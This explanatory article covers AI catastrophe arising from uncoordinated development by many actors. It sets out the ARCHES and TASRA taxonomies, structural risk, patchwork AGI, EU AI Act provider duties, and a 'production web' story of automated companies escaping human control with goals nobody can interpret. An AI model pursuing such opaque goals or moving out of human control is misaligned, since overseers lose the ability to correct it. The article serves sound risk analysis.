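# AI catastrophe with no identifiable creator: the risk from uncoordinated development by many actors

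## What the category covers

In the study of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), uncoordinated development is the case in which a catastrophic AI technology comes into being although no single company, state or research team was primarily responsible for it. The technology results from the separate decisions of many people, none of whom made the whole. A case belongs in this category if no one can identify the technology's creators, meaning the people or institutions whose decisions brought it into being. More familiar scenarios assume a laboratory that builds a powerful system and then misjudges it, loses control of it or turns it into a weapon. The computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) named the case in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. *TASRA*, by Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), lists it first in a classification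 of AI risks, under the name "diffusion of responsibility".

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction. They leave out futures in which people survive but stagnate, because they wanted an outcome concrete enough for researchers to agree that it matters. Critch and Russell classify every "societal-scale" harm, with extinction as the most extreme. A case can therefore fall under their 2023 heading without threatening anyone's survival.

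The central term of the 2020 work is prepotent AI. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and if the people alive at the time could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch imagines an AI that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that fossil fuels fall out of use and relations between states shift. This technology would transform the world, but it is not prepotent, because people could stop it by not answering the door.

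A machine could be prepotent without outthinking humans at everything. Critch and Krueger describe several capabilities that might be enough: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself faster than civilization can respond (a virus can kill a much more intelligent host this way), or persuading nations to cede control of their resources.

Misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, is prepotent AI that humanity would not survive. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he thinks "unsurvivable" is a better word than "misaligned", which was kept because some early readers preferred it. The definition depends only on the AI's effects, not on what any human or machine intended. Critch and Krueger expect most prepotent AI to be misaligned in this sense unless people make a great effort to prevent it. Their human fragility argument is that humans, unlike machines,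 need particular ranges of temperature, air, water and food, and most large changes to the planet would push conditions outside those ranges. This bears directly on uncoordinated development, because a technology developed without an overall plan has had no one making sure that it is safe as a whole.

Critch and Krueger's definitions of "system" and "deployment" allow for an MPAI without a maker. They define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate, so thousands of separately owned programs can count as one system. The deployment of an MPAI includes the moment at which a technology already in use becomes one, so it doesn't require anyone to launch it. They deliberately leave open whether a system that builds a second system has brought about what the second one does, such as making the Earth uninhabitable.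 They note that any scientific claim about what a system will not "bring about" has to settle this question first.

Intent alignment is a narrower idea than the alignment in "MPAI". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, speaking on the podcast AXRP (2021), described an intent-aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what you want it to do". The definitions allow such a system to be one component of an MPAI, but whether this could happen in practice is disputed.

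Intent alignment fits most naturally where one person hands a task to one system, which Critch and Krueger call single/single delegation. They always count the humans first:

- Single/multi delegation is one stakeholder handing tasks to several AI systems.
- Multi/single delegation is several stakeholders, such as the members of a committee, relying on one system.
- Multi/multi delegation is many stakeholders handing tasks to many systems, as in an economy.

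An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, though Critch and Krueger consider it an open question when an institution is that united. Critch gave the Future of Life Institute a hypothetical example of how quickly the number of stakeholders grows. Microsoft pays OpenAI to summarize its customers' emails, and Microsoft's developers decide what to fix based on the summaries. The customers are responsible for what they ask, Microsoft for what it provides and OpenAI for the summaries, but nobody is responsible for everything that happens.

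### The two decision trees

Both classifications are decision trees. The analyst starts from a bad outcome and answers questions about the people behind the technology until the case fits a type. Critch and Krueger start from the deployment of an MPAI, while Critch and Russell start from any harm that AI does to a whole society.

| Question | 2020 tree (MPAI deployment) | 2023 tree (societal-scale harm) |
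|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was a single team primarily responsible for developing the MPAI? If not: uncoordinated MPAI development (Type 1a) | Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not: diffusion of responsibility (Type 1) |
| 2 | Did the team recognize that the technology was or would become prepotent? If not: unrecognized prepotence (1b) | Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not: "bigger than expected" (Type 2) |
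| 3 | Did the team recognize the misalignment? If not: unrecognized misalignment (1c) | Did the creators expect a substantial risk to society? If not: "worse than expected" (Type 3) |
| 4 | Did the team permit the deployment? If not: involuntary deployment (1d). If so: voluntary deployment (1e) | Did the creators intend harm? If not: willful indifference (Type 4) |
| 5 | | Were the creators mainly state actors? If not: criminal weaponization (Type 5). If so: state weaponization (Type 6) |

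Every question after the first is about what "the team" or "the creators" knew, expected or wanted. Without a team, these questions have no answer, so a "no" in the first row ends the questioning in both trees.

Critch and Russell borrowed the method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and divide its possible causes into branches that leave nothing out. They fault an earlier taxonomy, by Roman Yampolskiy, for assuming that the creators of a system share one intention. They call their own Type 1 a "hedge" in case Types 2 to 6 are not exhaustive. The other types each describe a particular mistake or motive, while Type 1 covers whatever is left when the assumption of a unified creator fails, so its cases need not share a mechanism. Critch and Russell also concede that exhaustiveness is easy to achieve, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is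 a prime number would also leave nothing out. The category's place at the top of the tree is therefore not evidence that it is large or likely.

The two trees open with slightly different questions. Critch and Krueger ask who developed the technology. Critch and Russell ask who is accountable for creating it, and then describe Type 1 as covering cases in which no one is uniquely accountable for its "creation or use". Including use widens the category a good deal. In one of their stories, scientists publish an algorithm that answers questions about a person from freely available and purchasable data. Employers use it to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those rejected, now without work, steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests feed back into its predictions. This cycle has no single creator,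 even though the scientists who wrote the algorithm are easy to identify.

### Group A, Group B and "AI pollution"

Critch and Krueger illustrate Type 1a with two research groups. Group A deploys a powerful AI system that manages an online platform for developing machine-learning software. The system is not prepotent because it lacks some key cognitive ability. At around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group planned this combination or worked to make it survivable, so by the human fragility argument the resulting system is probably an MPAI. Some members of each group may have seen the danger and carried on, because each group had its own reasons to keep working on its product. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon because each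 benefits from doing so.

Whether the example fits the definition depends on which test of responsibility is used. In the tree, the test is whether a single team was *primarily* responsible. When Critch and Krueger discuss the two groups, the test becomes whether either was *solely* responsible. Group A clearly was not solely responsible, but it ran the system and left it free to take up outside code, so one could fairly hold it primarily responsible for the result. "Primarily" gives a smaller and more useful category. Under "solely", almost any AI product would qualify, since developers everywhere build on work that others have published.

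They also suggest using the label when developers are too poorly coordinated to have a clear consensus on whether their technology will be prepotent or misaligned. In that situation everybody may know the developers' names, but the later questions in the tree are about a shared state of mind that the developers don't have.

To avoid this type of risk, Critch and Krueger call for careful and respected assessments of publicly available algorithms and hardware, covering what the pieces could do in combination. Group B's algorithm may be harmless wherever Group B tests it, so an inspector would have to consider it alongside other pieces to find the danger. Critch and Krueger warn that without such assessments, the world could accumulate "AI pollution" that might eventually set off an MPAI or amount to one. They compare this to environmental damage, to which each polluter adds a little.

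Critch and Krueger classify a race in which two teams cut back on safety to beat each other as a "Tier 2" risk, a social condition that makes the deployment of an MPAI more likely. The five types in their tree are "Tier 1" risks, the deployment events themselves. The racing teams are identifiable, so if one of them wins and releases an MPAI without recognizing it as one, the case is Type 1b or 1c. They note that a race can also make uncoordinated development more likely. The economic displacement of humans is also a Tier 2 condition, but it is much closer to this category. If automated companies came to sustain and expand an economy without people, Critch and Krueger would count that economy as a Type 1a risk in its own right, because no single human decision-maker would have been responsible for developing it.

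### No creator and no preventer

Writers on this subject often combine the claim that nobody can be identified as the technology's creator with the claim that nobody has the duty to prevent the catastrophe. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that in Type 1a nobody in particular is responsible, and therefore nobody in particular is attentive to preventing the disaster. Critch and Russell build their tree on the question of who created the technology, but when they discuss remedies they write of a harmful path that no individual company "might be responsible for preventing". The two claims are easy to confuse because "responsible" can mean either having brought something about or having the job of preventing it.

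Either claim can be true without the other. Many firms made the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and no single firm created the damage. Governments still took on the duty of stopping it in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Critch and Krueger cite the protocol, reached only fourteen years after scientists discovered the harm, as a success of coordination. Similarly, a food agency can be responsible for keeping lead out of food it did not grow. Critch and Russell propose that one or more institutions oversee the worldwide behavior of algorithms. These institutions would have a duty to prevent harm from technology they did not create.

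In the reverse case, the creator is known but no one is responsible for preventing harm. For example, a well-known company might release a model whose weights anyone can download, then go bankrupt in a country whose laws put no one in charge of what follows. Whether anyone is paying attention is a separate question, because an agency may have a formal duty to monitor the risk and never do so.

These cases call for different remedies. Tracing the creator helps prevent a catastrophe only if the creator can still intervene. Assigning the duty of prevention requires finding someone with the power to act, but not finding the creator.

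### Structural risk

The idea that AI could do great harm without a culprit is older than either tree. Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who argued for a "structural perspective" in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, which helped to start and widen the war. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Their AI example is data processing good enough for one state to track another's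 hidden missiles and submarines. The threatened state would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the fighting that followed need not involve AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would have changed if one agent had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and stopping a criminal prevents that criminal's misuse. In many other situations, they observe, the level of risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

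Structural risk depends on what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, while uncoordinated development depends on who made the technology. Either can occur without the other. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person after engineers had switched off its emergency braking. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The causes were partly structural, but it was clear who had configured the car. In the case of Group A and Group B, there is arguably no single creator, but one changed decision would have prevented that particular disaster: Group B could have kept its algorithm private, or Group A could have restricted its system. The case becomes structural only if somebody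 else would soon have published much the same algorithm.

"Structural risk" and "Type 1a" also name different kinds of things. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, treats structure as a lens for analyzing any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, though one can ask what share is Type 1a, because the 2020 tree assigns each MPAI deployment to exactly one type.

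Later writers have nonetheless tended to use "structural" as the name of a group of risks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, but warn that the four areas overlap. They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safety controls. They add that most failures of multi/multi alignment, in Critch and Krueger's sense, would be primarily structural. The paper excludes structural risks from its scope, on the grounds that they often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address.

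Related terms draw the boundary differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the corresponding category "systemic" risk, meaning threats that no single actor intended, even if a single actor created them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists "accountability diffusion" among the ethical implications of many AI systems interacting. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test doesn't imply this, since one can blame the Uber engineers for switching off the brake and still think that other engineers under the same pressure would have done it too.

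## Who counts as the creator of an AI system

Both decision trees begin with a search for one team or group behind the technology. With many AI products this search is hard, because several companies supply the parts and others keep changing the product after its release. *How to Allocate Responsibility Along the AI Value Chain*, a short text on European law, lists general-purpose models, cloud services and data among the inputs that come from different companies. (A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, as the models behind chatbots do.)

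### One product, layer by layer

In a hypothetical example, a software vendor builds an AI agent that orders medicines for hospitals. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to take actions as well as write text. The vendor starts with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify. It fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on past hospital orders. It then connects the model to wholesalers' websites and a payment system, using orchestration software that divides each job into steps and sends each step to the right tool. Many companies will build products in much this way, according to *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from the industry foundation AAIF. Hospitals buy and run the agent, and their pharmacists tell it never to let essential drugs run out.

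One morning a wholesaler mistakenly posts that an antibiotic is running short. AI agents at several hundred hospitals read the notice, and each follows its pharmacist's instructions and orders six months' supply. The orders cause a real shortage, and patients at other hospitals go without the drug.

| Layer | Who could have foreseen the shortage? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Nobody. The chip maker sells hardware for any use, and the cloud company sees computing loads, not orders. | The cloud company could have shut down the servers if someone had warned it. The chip maker had no means to act. |
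| Training data | Nobody. The people who wrote the text had never heard of the product. | Nobody. Authors cannot take their text back out of a trained model. |
| Base model | The developer, but only in general terms: it could expect people to build purchasing agents. | Nobody, once the weights were public. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies. |
| Fine-tuning | The vendor, if it had noticed panic buying in the old orders. | The vendor, by leaving those records out. |
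| Tools and orchestration | The vendor, which knew that the agent could spend money without approval. | The vendor, by limiting the size of an order. |
| Operator | Each hospital knew its own orders but not those of other hospitals. | Each hospital could have stopped its own agent, which was a small part of the problem. |
| User | The pharmacist could see that the order was unusually large. | The pharmacist could have canceled that one order. |

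The vendor is the strongest candidate for creator. It chose the training records and the spending limits, and a limit on order size would have prevented the shortage. This holds only if most of the hospitals use the same vendor. If they had bought similar agents from fifty vendors, a limit set by any one vendor would have changed little, and each could truthfully say that its own customers' orders were too small to matter. The product is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell whether the shortage has a creator from the product's design alone, without knowing what share of the hospitals each vendor supplied.

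It also matters who runs the base model. If the vendor had rented a closed model, which stays on its developer's servers, the developer might have noticed hundreds of agents buying the same drug and could have cut them off. A developer that releases its weights can do neither. The vendor gains control of the model but doesn't learn everything the developer knows about it. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose makers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source asks for. The company best placed to change the ordering agent therefore probably doesn't know what data its base model was trained on.

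Concern about this is common among academics. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 papers and found that researchers describe unclear attribution of responsibility as one source of large-scale risk. The review did not assess whether the researchers are right.

### How one creator becomes many

Suppose instead that one team builds a powerful system on its own and answers for all of it. Critch and Krueger doubt that this situation would last. Their multiplicity thesis is that soon after one person can effectively delegate to one powerful AI system, other people will probably have incentives to share control of it, and its creators or other institutions will probably have incentives to reproduce it. They describe four pathways:

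- Outsiders try to own the system or share control of it, because it could have such a large impact.
- The creators disagree about how to use it.
- The creators copy it and sell the copies.
- Other research groups see what it can do and build their own.

The number of stakeholders grows when outsiders claim a stake in an AI system or its creators disagree among themselves, and the number of systems grows when others buy or imitate it. If both happen, delegation from one stakeholder to one system (single/single) becomes delegation from many stakeholders to many systems (multi/multi).

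Internal disagreement makes it difficult to say when an institution counts as a single stakeholder. A team might be united enough to count as one while it is building a system, but not once the system works. The suggested reasons are that its members may never have expected to succeed, and so may never have discussed what to do next, and that success raises the stakes of any disagreement. The 2020 tree would still count such a team as the developer, so the case would not be Type 1a. But the tree's last question, whether the team permitted the deployment, might have no clear answer if half the team permitted it and half did not.

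Even a united company divides up the search for danger. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) mainly explains this requirement, on the grounds that it most needs clarification. Dividing these responsibilities makes it harder to say what "the team" recognized, since the people who check for risks may have seen something that the people who decide on a release did not. It does not make the AI system's creator hard to find, because the company remains one organization with one management.

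The multiplicity thesis is a claim about incentives, which can fail to produce results if, for example, a government forbids copying or a system is too expensive to reproduce. The pathway through imitation is the easiest to check, because several groups measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

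The lag has moved in no steady direction. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026. Estimates also vary with the test:

- The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general capability.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, finds a longer lag in computer security.
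- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private.

The gap between public and private test scores suggests that some open models owe part of their scores to training on public questions, so the shorter estimates may be too low. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. With both corrections, the first developer to reach a dangerous capability might be the only one that has it for most of a year, and the trees' first question would have a clear answer for at least that long.

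These figures support the multiplicity thesis, but they don't show that creators can no longer be identified. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a known creator, and imitation adds more known creators. It becomes hard to tell who made what only when other people alter the released weights and connect the resulting models.

### General ability from an assembly of parts

A creator is even harder to identify if no single system has the dangerous ability. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated AI services, each limited to certain tasks, than from one system that does everything. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, examines what this idea means for safety. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as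 AI that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which has general intelligence by itself.

A group of AI agents could produce a financial report even if no member could do financial analysis alone. For example, Agent A would ask Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C would extract revenue and income figures from the filings, Agent D would write and run code to find trends, and Agent A would combine the results.

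Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow mainly for economic reasons. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for specialized models. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, let agents find tools and exchange work. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if the cost falls close to zero, it could grow faster than the safety measures meant for it.

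General ability might then build up slowly as agents add skills, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator to divide the work. The network might not need an orchestrator, since agents could buy skills from one another directly. It could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues count such a network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the humans do only narrow jobs and the agents set the objectives.

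They warn that a network of this kind "may lack a clear moment of arrival". A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but no one releases the network. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information. A patchwork may therefore have no deployment date, as well as no team, to which the later questions in the 2020 tree could apply.

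Part of the case for the hypothesis has weakened since December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues relied on the gaps in individual models' abilities, noting that most models could complete only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. By September 2026, Mozilla reported that one closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, could complete tasks that would take a person about twelve hours, with a 50% success rate. The more a single model can do, the less reason there is to combine it with others. The cost argument has held up better. In the same Mozilla report, the best open model trailed the best closed one by three points on a general index, at 60% of the price, so buyers still have a reason to mix models.

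An assembly can have a single creator. If one company built agents A to D and the software that connects them, it would count as the creator under both trees. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about deliberate attempts to build AGI from modules, where the developers could add safeguards as they went. They worry more about networks that nobody designed, such as one where the four agents belong to four companies and find each other through a shared standard. This is the case of Group A and Group B with many more groups.

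### Diffuse economies, oligarchies and rival blocs

The answer to the trees' first question depends largely on how the industry is arranged. The question combines whether anyone can list the creators with whether those creators form one unit. In a diffuse economy, both are in doubt. In an oligarchy or a contest between blocs, the creators are easy to list but may not be united, so people disagree about how to classify these cases.

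In a diffuse economy, thousands of companies and individuals adapt models and set them to trade with each other. If the combined activity of these models caused a catastrophe, the answer would be no in both decision trees.

A diffuse economy could produce both types of catastrophe. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes the supply of open models as crowded and their adoption as "brutally concentrated", so thousands of derivatives may come from a handful of base models. If a flaw inherited from a base model caused the damage, that model's developer could reasonably count as primarily responsible. The developer would be a much weaker candidate if the damage came from how the derivatives interacted, as in the antibiotic shortage.

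In an oligarchy, a few firms each make a whole system, from training to the finished product. The market for closed models already looks like this. Interconnects counts four substantive providers, and Mozilla found that the top four models on a leading index in September 2026 were all closed. If one firm's system caused a catastrophe, that firm would be the single team, and the next question would be what the firm had recognized. This would be true even if three rivals had similar systems, though the risk might be structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense if one of the rivals would soon have done the same thing.

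The disputed cases are those in which the firms' work is intertwined. Suppose one firm publishes a training method, a second improves it, and a third uses the improved method to train a system on computers rented from a fourth. The system then causes a catastrophe that depended on all four contributions. One can argue that the system has no identifiable creator, since no single team was primarily responsible. One can also argue that its creators are four well-known companies, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, and that it is misleading to group this case with those involving thousands of developers.

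Critch and Russell's wording doesn't settle whether a small group of firms counts as a "unified group". Their examples of one are a company, a military and a social movement. A social movement may have no common management or budget, so four firms with a working safety agreement could be at least as unified. However, Critch and Russell also discuss a future "AI industry" as something diffuse that could threaten the world, and they compare it to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or regulate. They give no measure of unity, but a sensible one would be whether the firms can make and keep a joint decision about the technology. The classification could then change if the firms signed or broke an agreement, even if who built what stayed the same. Whether a few firms could in fact stop development is also disputed.

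When the actors are rival blocs, governments may also count as creators. Within a bloc, companies usually write the software, while the state may fund it, order it, restrict it or take it over. This is the pathway of outside claims on a larger scale. If an army commissions a system and a contractor builds it to the army's specifications, the two can reasonably count as one group, and Critch and Russell's last question, whether state actors were mainly responsible, would then apply. A government that only decides what may be sold is harder to classify. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission has had the power since August 2, 2026 to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. A government that orders a dangerous system helps to create it, but the questions in the two trees are about creation,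 so they don't cover a government that merely fails to block one.

Between blocs, who counts as the creator again depends on what causes the damage. If one bloc's system causes it, that bloc's developers are the creators, even if a race hurried them. If the damage comes from two rival systems reacting to each other, such as automated military systems that escalate a crisis, neither side made the combination, so it has no identifiable creator even though the two sides know who each other are. Blocs also share components. American companies can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, fine-tune it and sell products built on it, and neither Beijing nor Washington would then control the whole product.

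### When AI systems write AI systems

It can also be less clear that a single company is the creator of its next model if AI systems do much of the work. Critch and Russell describe this in their story of the production web, an imagined network of automated companies that supply one another and no longer need humans. Early in the story, several firms sell software that helps managers make decisions, and one firm then makes a version that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Critch and Krueger describe a more extreme case, in which an AI that outperforms the world's scientists and engineers builds prepotent systems if "whatever decision process determines its priorities" directs it to do so, and they do not say that this process has to be human.

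Automation of this kind does not by itself leave a system without a creator. If a company sets the goal, pays for the computing power, tests the result and decides to release it, the company is still the single team in the 2020 tree, even if none of its employees wrote the code. However, the company may understand the system less well. People who have not read the code or designed the experiments are more likely to miss that a system is prepotent or misaligned, and those failures belong to Types 1b and 1c.

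The case moves toward Type 1a if the agent keeps rewriting itself after the company sells it. It might use code and tools from many sources until it barely resembles what the company tested. Under the "primarily" test, the company would count less clearly as the creator with each change it neither made nor approved.

### The "provider" in European law

The EU's AI Act handles the same difficulty by assigning duties for a product to its "provider". Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider is any person, company or public body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. The words "has one developed" mean that a company cannot avoid the role by hiring a contractor or, on a natural reading,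 by leaving the work to an AI system. Free downloads count as placing a model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

An AI system and the model it contains can have different providers. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. In the hospital example, the developer of the open-weight model is its provider, and the vendor is the provider of the ordering agent.

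The role of provider can also pass to a distributor, importer, user organization or other third party. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens when one of them puts its own brand on a high-risk system, modifies such a system substantially, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital would become the provider if it turned the ordering agent into a tool for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Most of a provider's duties do not apply yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

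Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on hospital records would use a tiny fraction of that. Modifiers who exceed the threshold have to document only their own changes and the new training data. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the guidelines set fixed thresholds for modifiers who cannot know or estimate how much computing power the original took.

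The test remains the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce model providers' duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Computing power is a rough guide to danger. Group B's algorithm in Critch and Krueger's example might take very little computing to add, yet it supplies the one ability that Group A's system lacked. According to Slaughter and May, the criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of such a change. A dangerous modification that takes little computing might therefore, in principle, make the modifier a provider. The Commission describes the rule more narrowly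 in its FAQ, where modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's computing power.

Duties can go unperformed when a modification falls below the threshold. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), points out that a fine-tuned model may have different biases and risks from the original, but that there may be no one who has to update its documentation. The guidelines seem to imply that responsibility stays with the original provider, even though it did not make the changes. Orrick sees an exception if the modifier sells the model under its own name. For finished systems, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behavior drifts in ways no one can trace.

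For most products, then, the Act identifies a provider, and a regulator can act on that, though liability for harm is a separate question. But the Act identifies providers one product at a time. If fifty vendors' agents caused the antibiotic shortage, the law would identify fifty agent providers and perhaps a few model providers, but no provider of the fifty agents as a group, because nobody placed the group on the market. The Act's systemic-risk duties partly fill this gap by requiring providers of the most capable models to assess large-scale risks from the use of their models as well as from their development. However, those duties generally start at 10²⁵ training operations, and a provider that has released its weights cannot see who is using them or what other companies' agents are doing at the same time.

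## The case for a separate risk

In the antibiotic shortage, nobody had the job of making the fifty vendors' agents safe as a group. Critch, Krueger and several later writers argue that such a gap could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, even if no company did anything unusual. They want researchers to treat this as a risk in its own right, because most safety work concerns a particular developer or system.

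### Fragility and missing effort

Critch and Krueger's version of the case starts from the human fragility argument, which is that most possible states of the Earth would kill people. Machines are hardier, and already run on the seabed, in space and on Mars. They compare a prepotent AI built without regard to safety to a planet picked at random, which would most likely be uninhabitable. Critch and Krueger concede that any particular route to extinction, such as the loss of oxygen from the atmosphere, is unlikely, but there are many routes and any one of them would be enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose human survival depends on twenty separate conditions, and an uncontrolled transformation of the planet has a 5% chance of breaking each. The chance that all twenty hold is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

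If this is right, surviving a prepotent technology takes deliberate effort. The comparison with a random planet could mislead, since people design AI technology and want to survive. Critch and Krueger allow for this by saying that the kind of prepotent AI people are likely to build depends on how much coordinated work goes into safety, but they don't estimate how much would be enough. They mention Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which predicts catastrophic failure in complex, tightly coupled systems. They also mention research on high-reliability organizations, some of which have run hazardous systems for decades without incident, but a prepotent technology would have to stay safe indefinitely.

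The last step is about uncoordinated development in particular. A single team might misjudge its system, but it has a reason to examine the whole of it. If no one is responsible for the whole, Critch and Krueger warn, coordinated safety measures "might be sorely lacking". This step is less secure than the others, because people sometimes do necessary work that nobody assigned to them. Critch and Krueger give the example of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy that created and governs some of the protocols computers use to exchange data. In support of the step, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US market in minutes. People later reversed that damage.

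Their main example of uncoordinated development on a planetary scale is an economy that no longer needs people. Idealistic founders might set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient. These could later spread into mining, oil and forestry and supply one another with raw materials. If a group of them could sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans, people would have nothing to trade and so no economic influence over the corporations. By the fragility argument, the economy's waste and resource use would probably be lethal unless the leading corporations provided something like welfare and environmental protection for humans who contributed nothing to output.

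However, people can lose their bargaining power in an economy well before they lose the ability to stop it. An economy that people could switch off, but never agree to switch off, is not prepotent. Critch and Krueger call an AI "extinctive" if it leads to an extinction that people could have prevented at every point, and they mostly leave such cases aside. Yet in much of the later stories, people could still stop the economy, and the danger comes from their failure to agree to do so. The power of the machines becomes a danger only much later.

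### The production web

Critch and Russell's story of the production web describes in detail how an economy could get that far. Competing firms base their management software on a published algorithm that combines language processing with planning. The software's advice is so good that managers let it run their staff, and companies in nearly every industry adopt it. After a version for engineering appears, software and robots can soon do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, and average quality of life rises in almost every country. Some companies insist on keeping human workers but fall behind, and almost every company eventually automates fully or closes.

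Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because the deals close faster. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight, real estate and precision manufacturing supplies everything its members need. Nobody can say exactly what these companies are aiming at, because their goals are encoded in large networks of parameters that people can't interpret. Their software learned by imitating human executives, so each company pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Auditors learn little, and the human directors still on the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells an earlier version of the story, in which the courts don't help either, because antitrust policy is concerned with whether consumers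 are worse off, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

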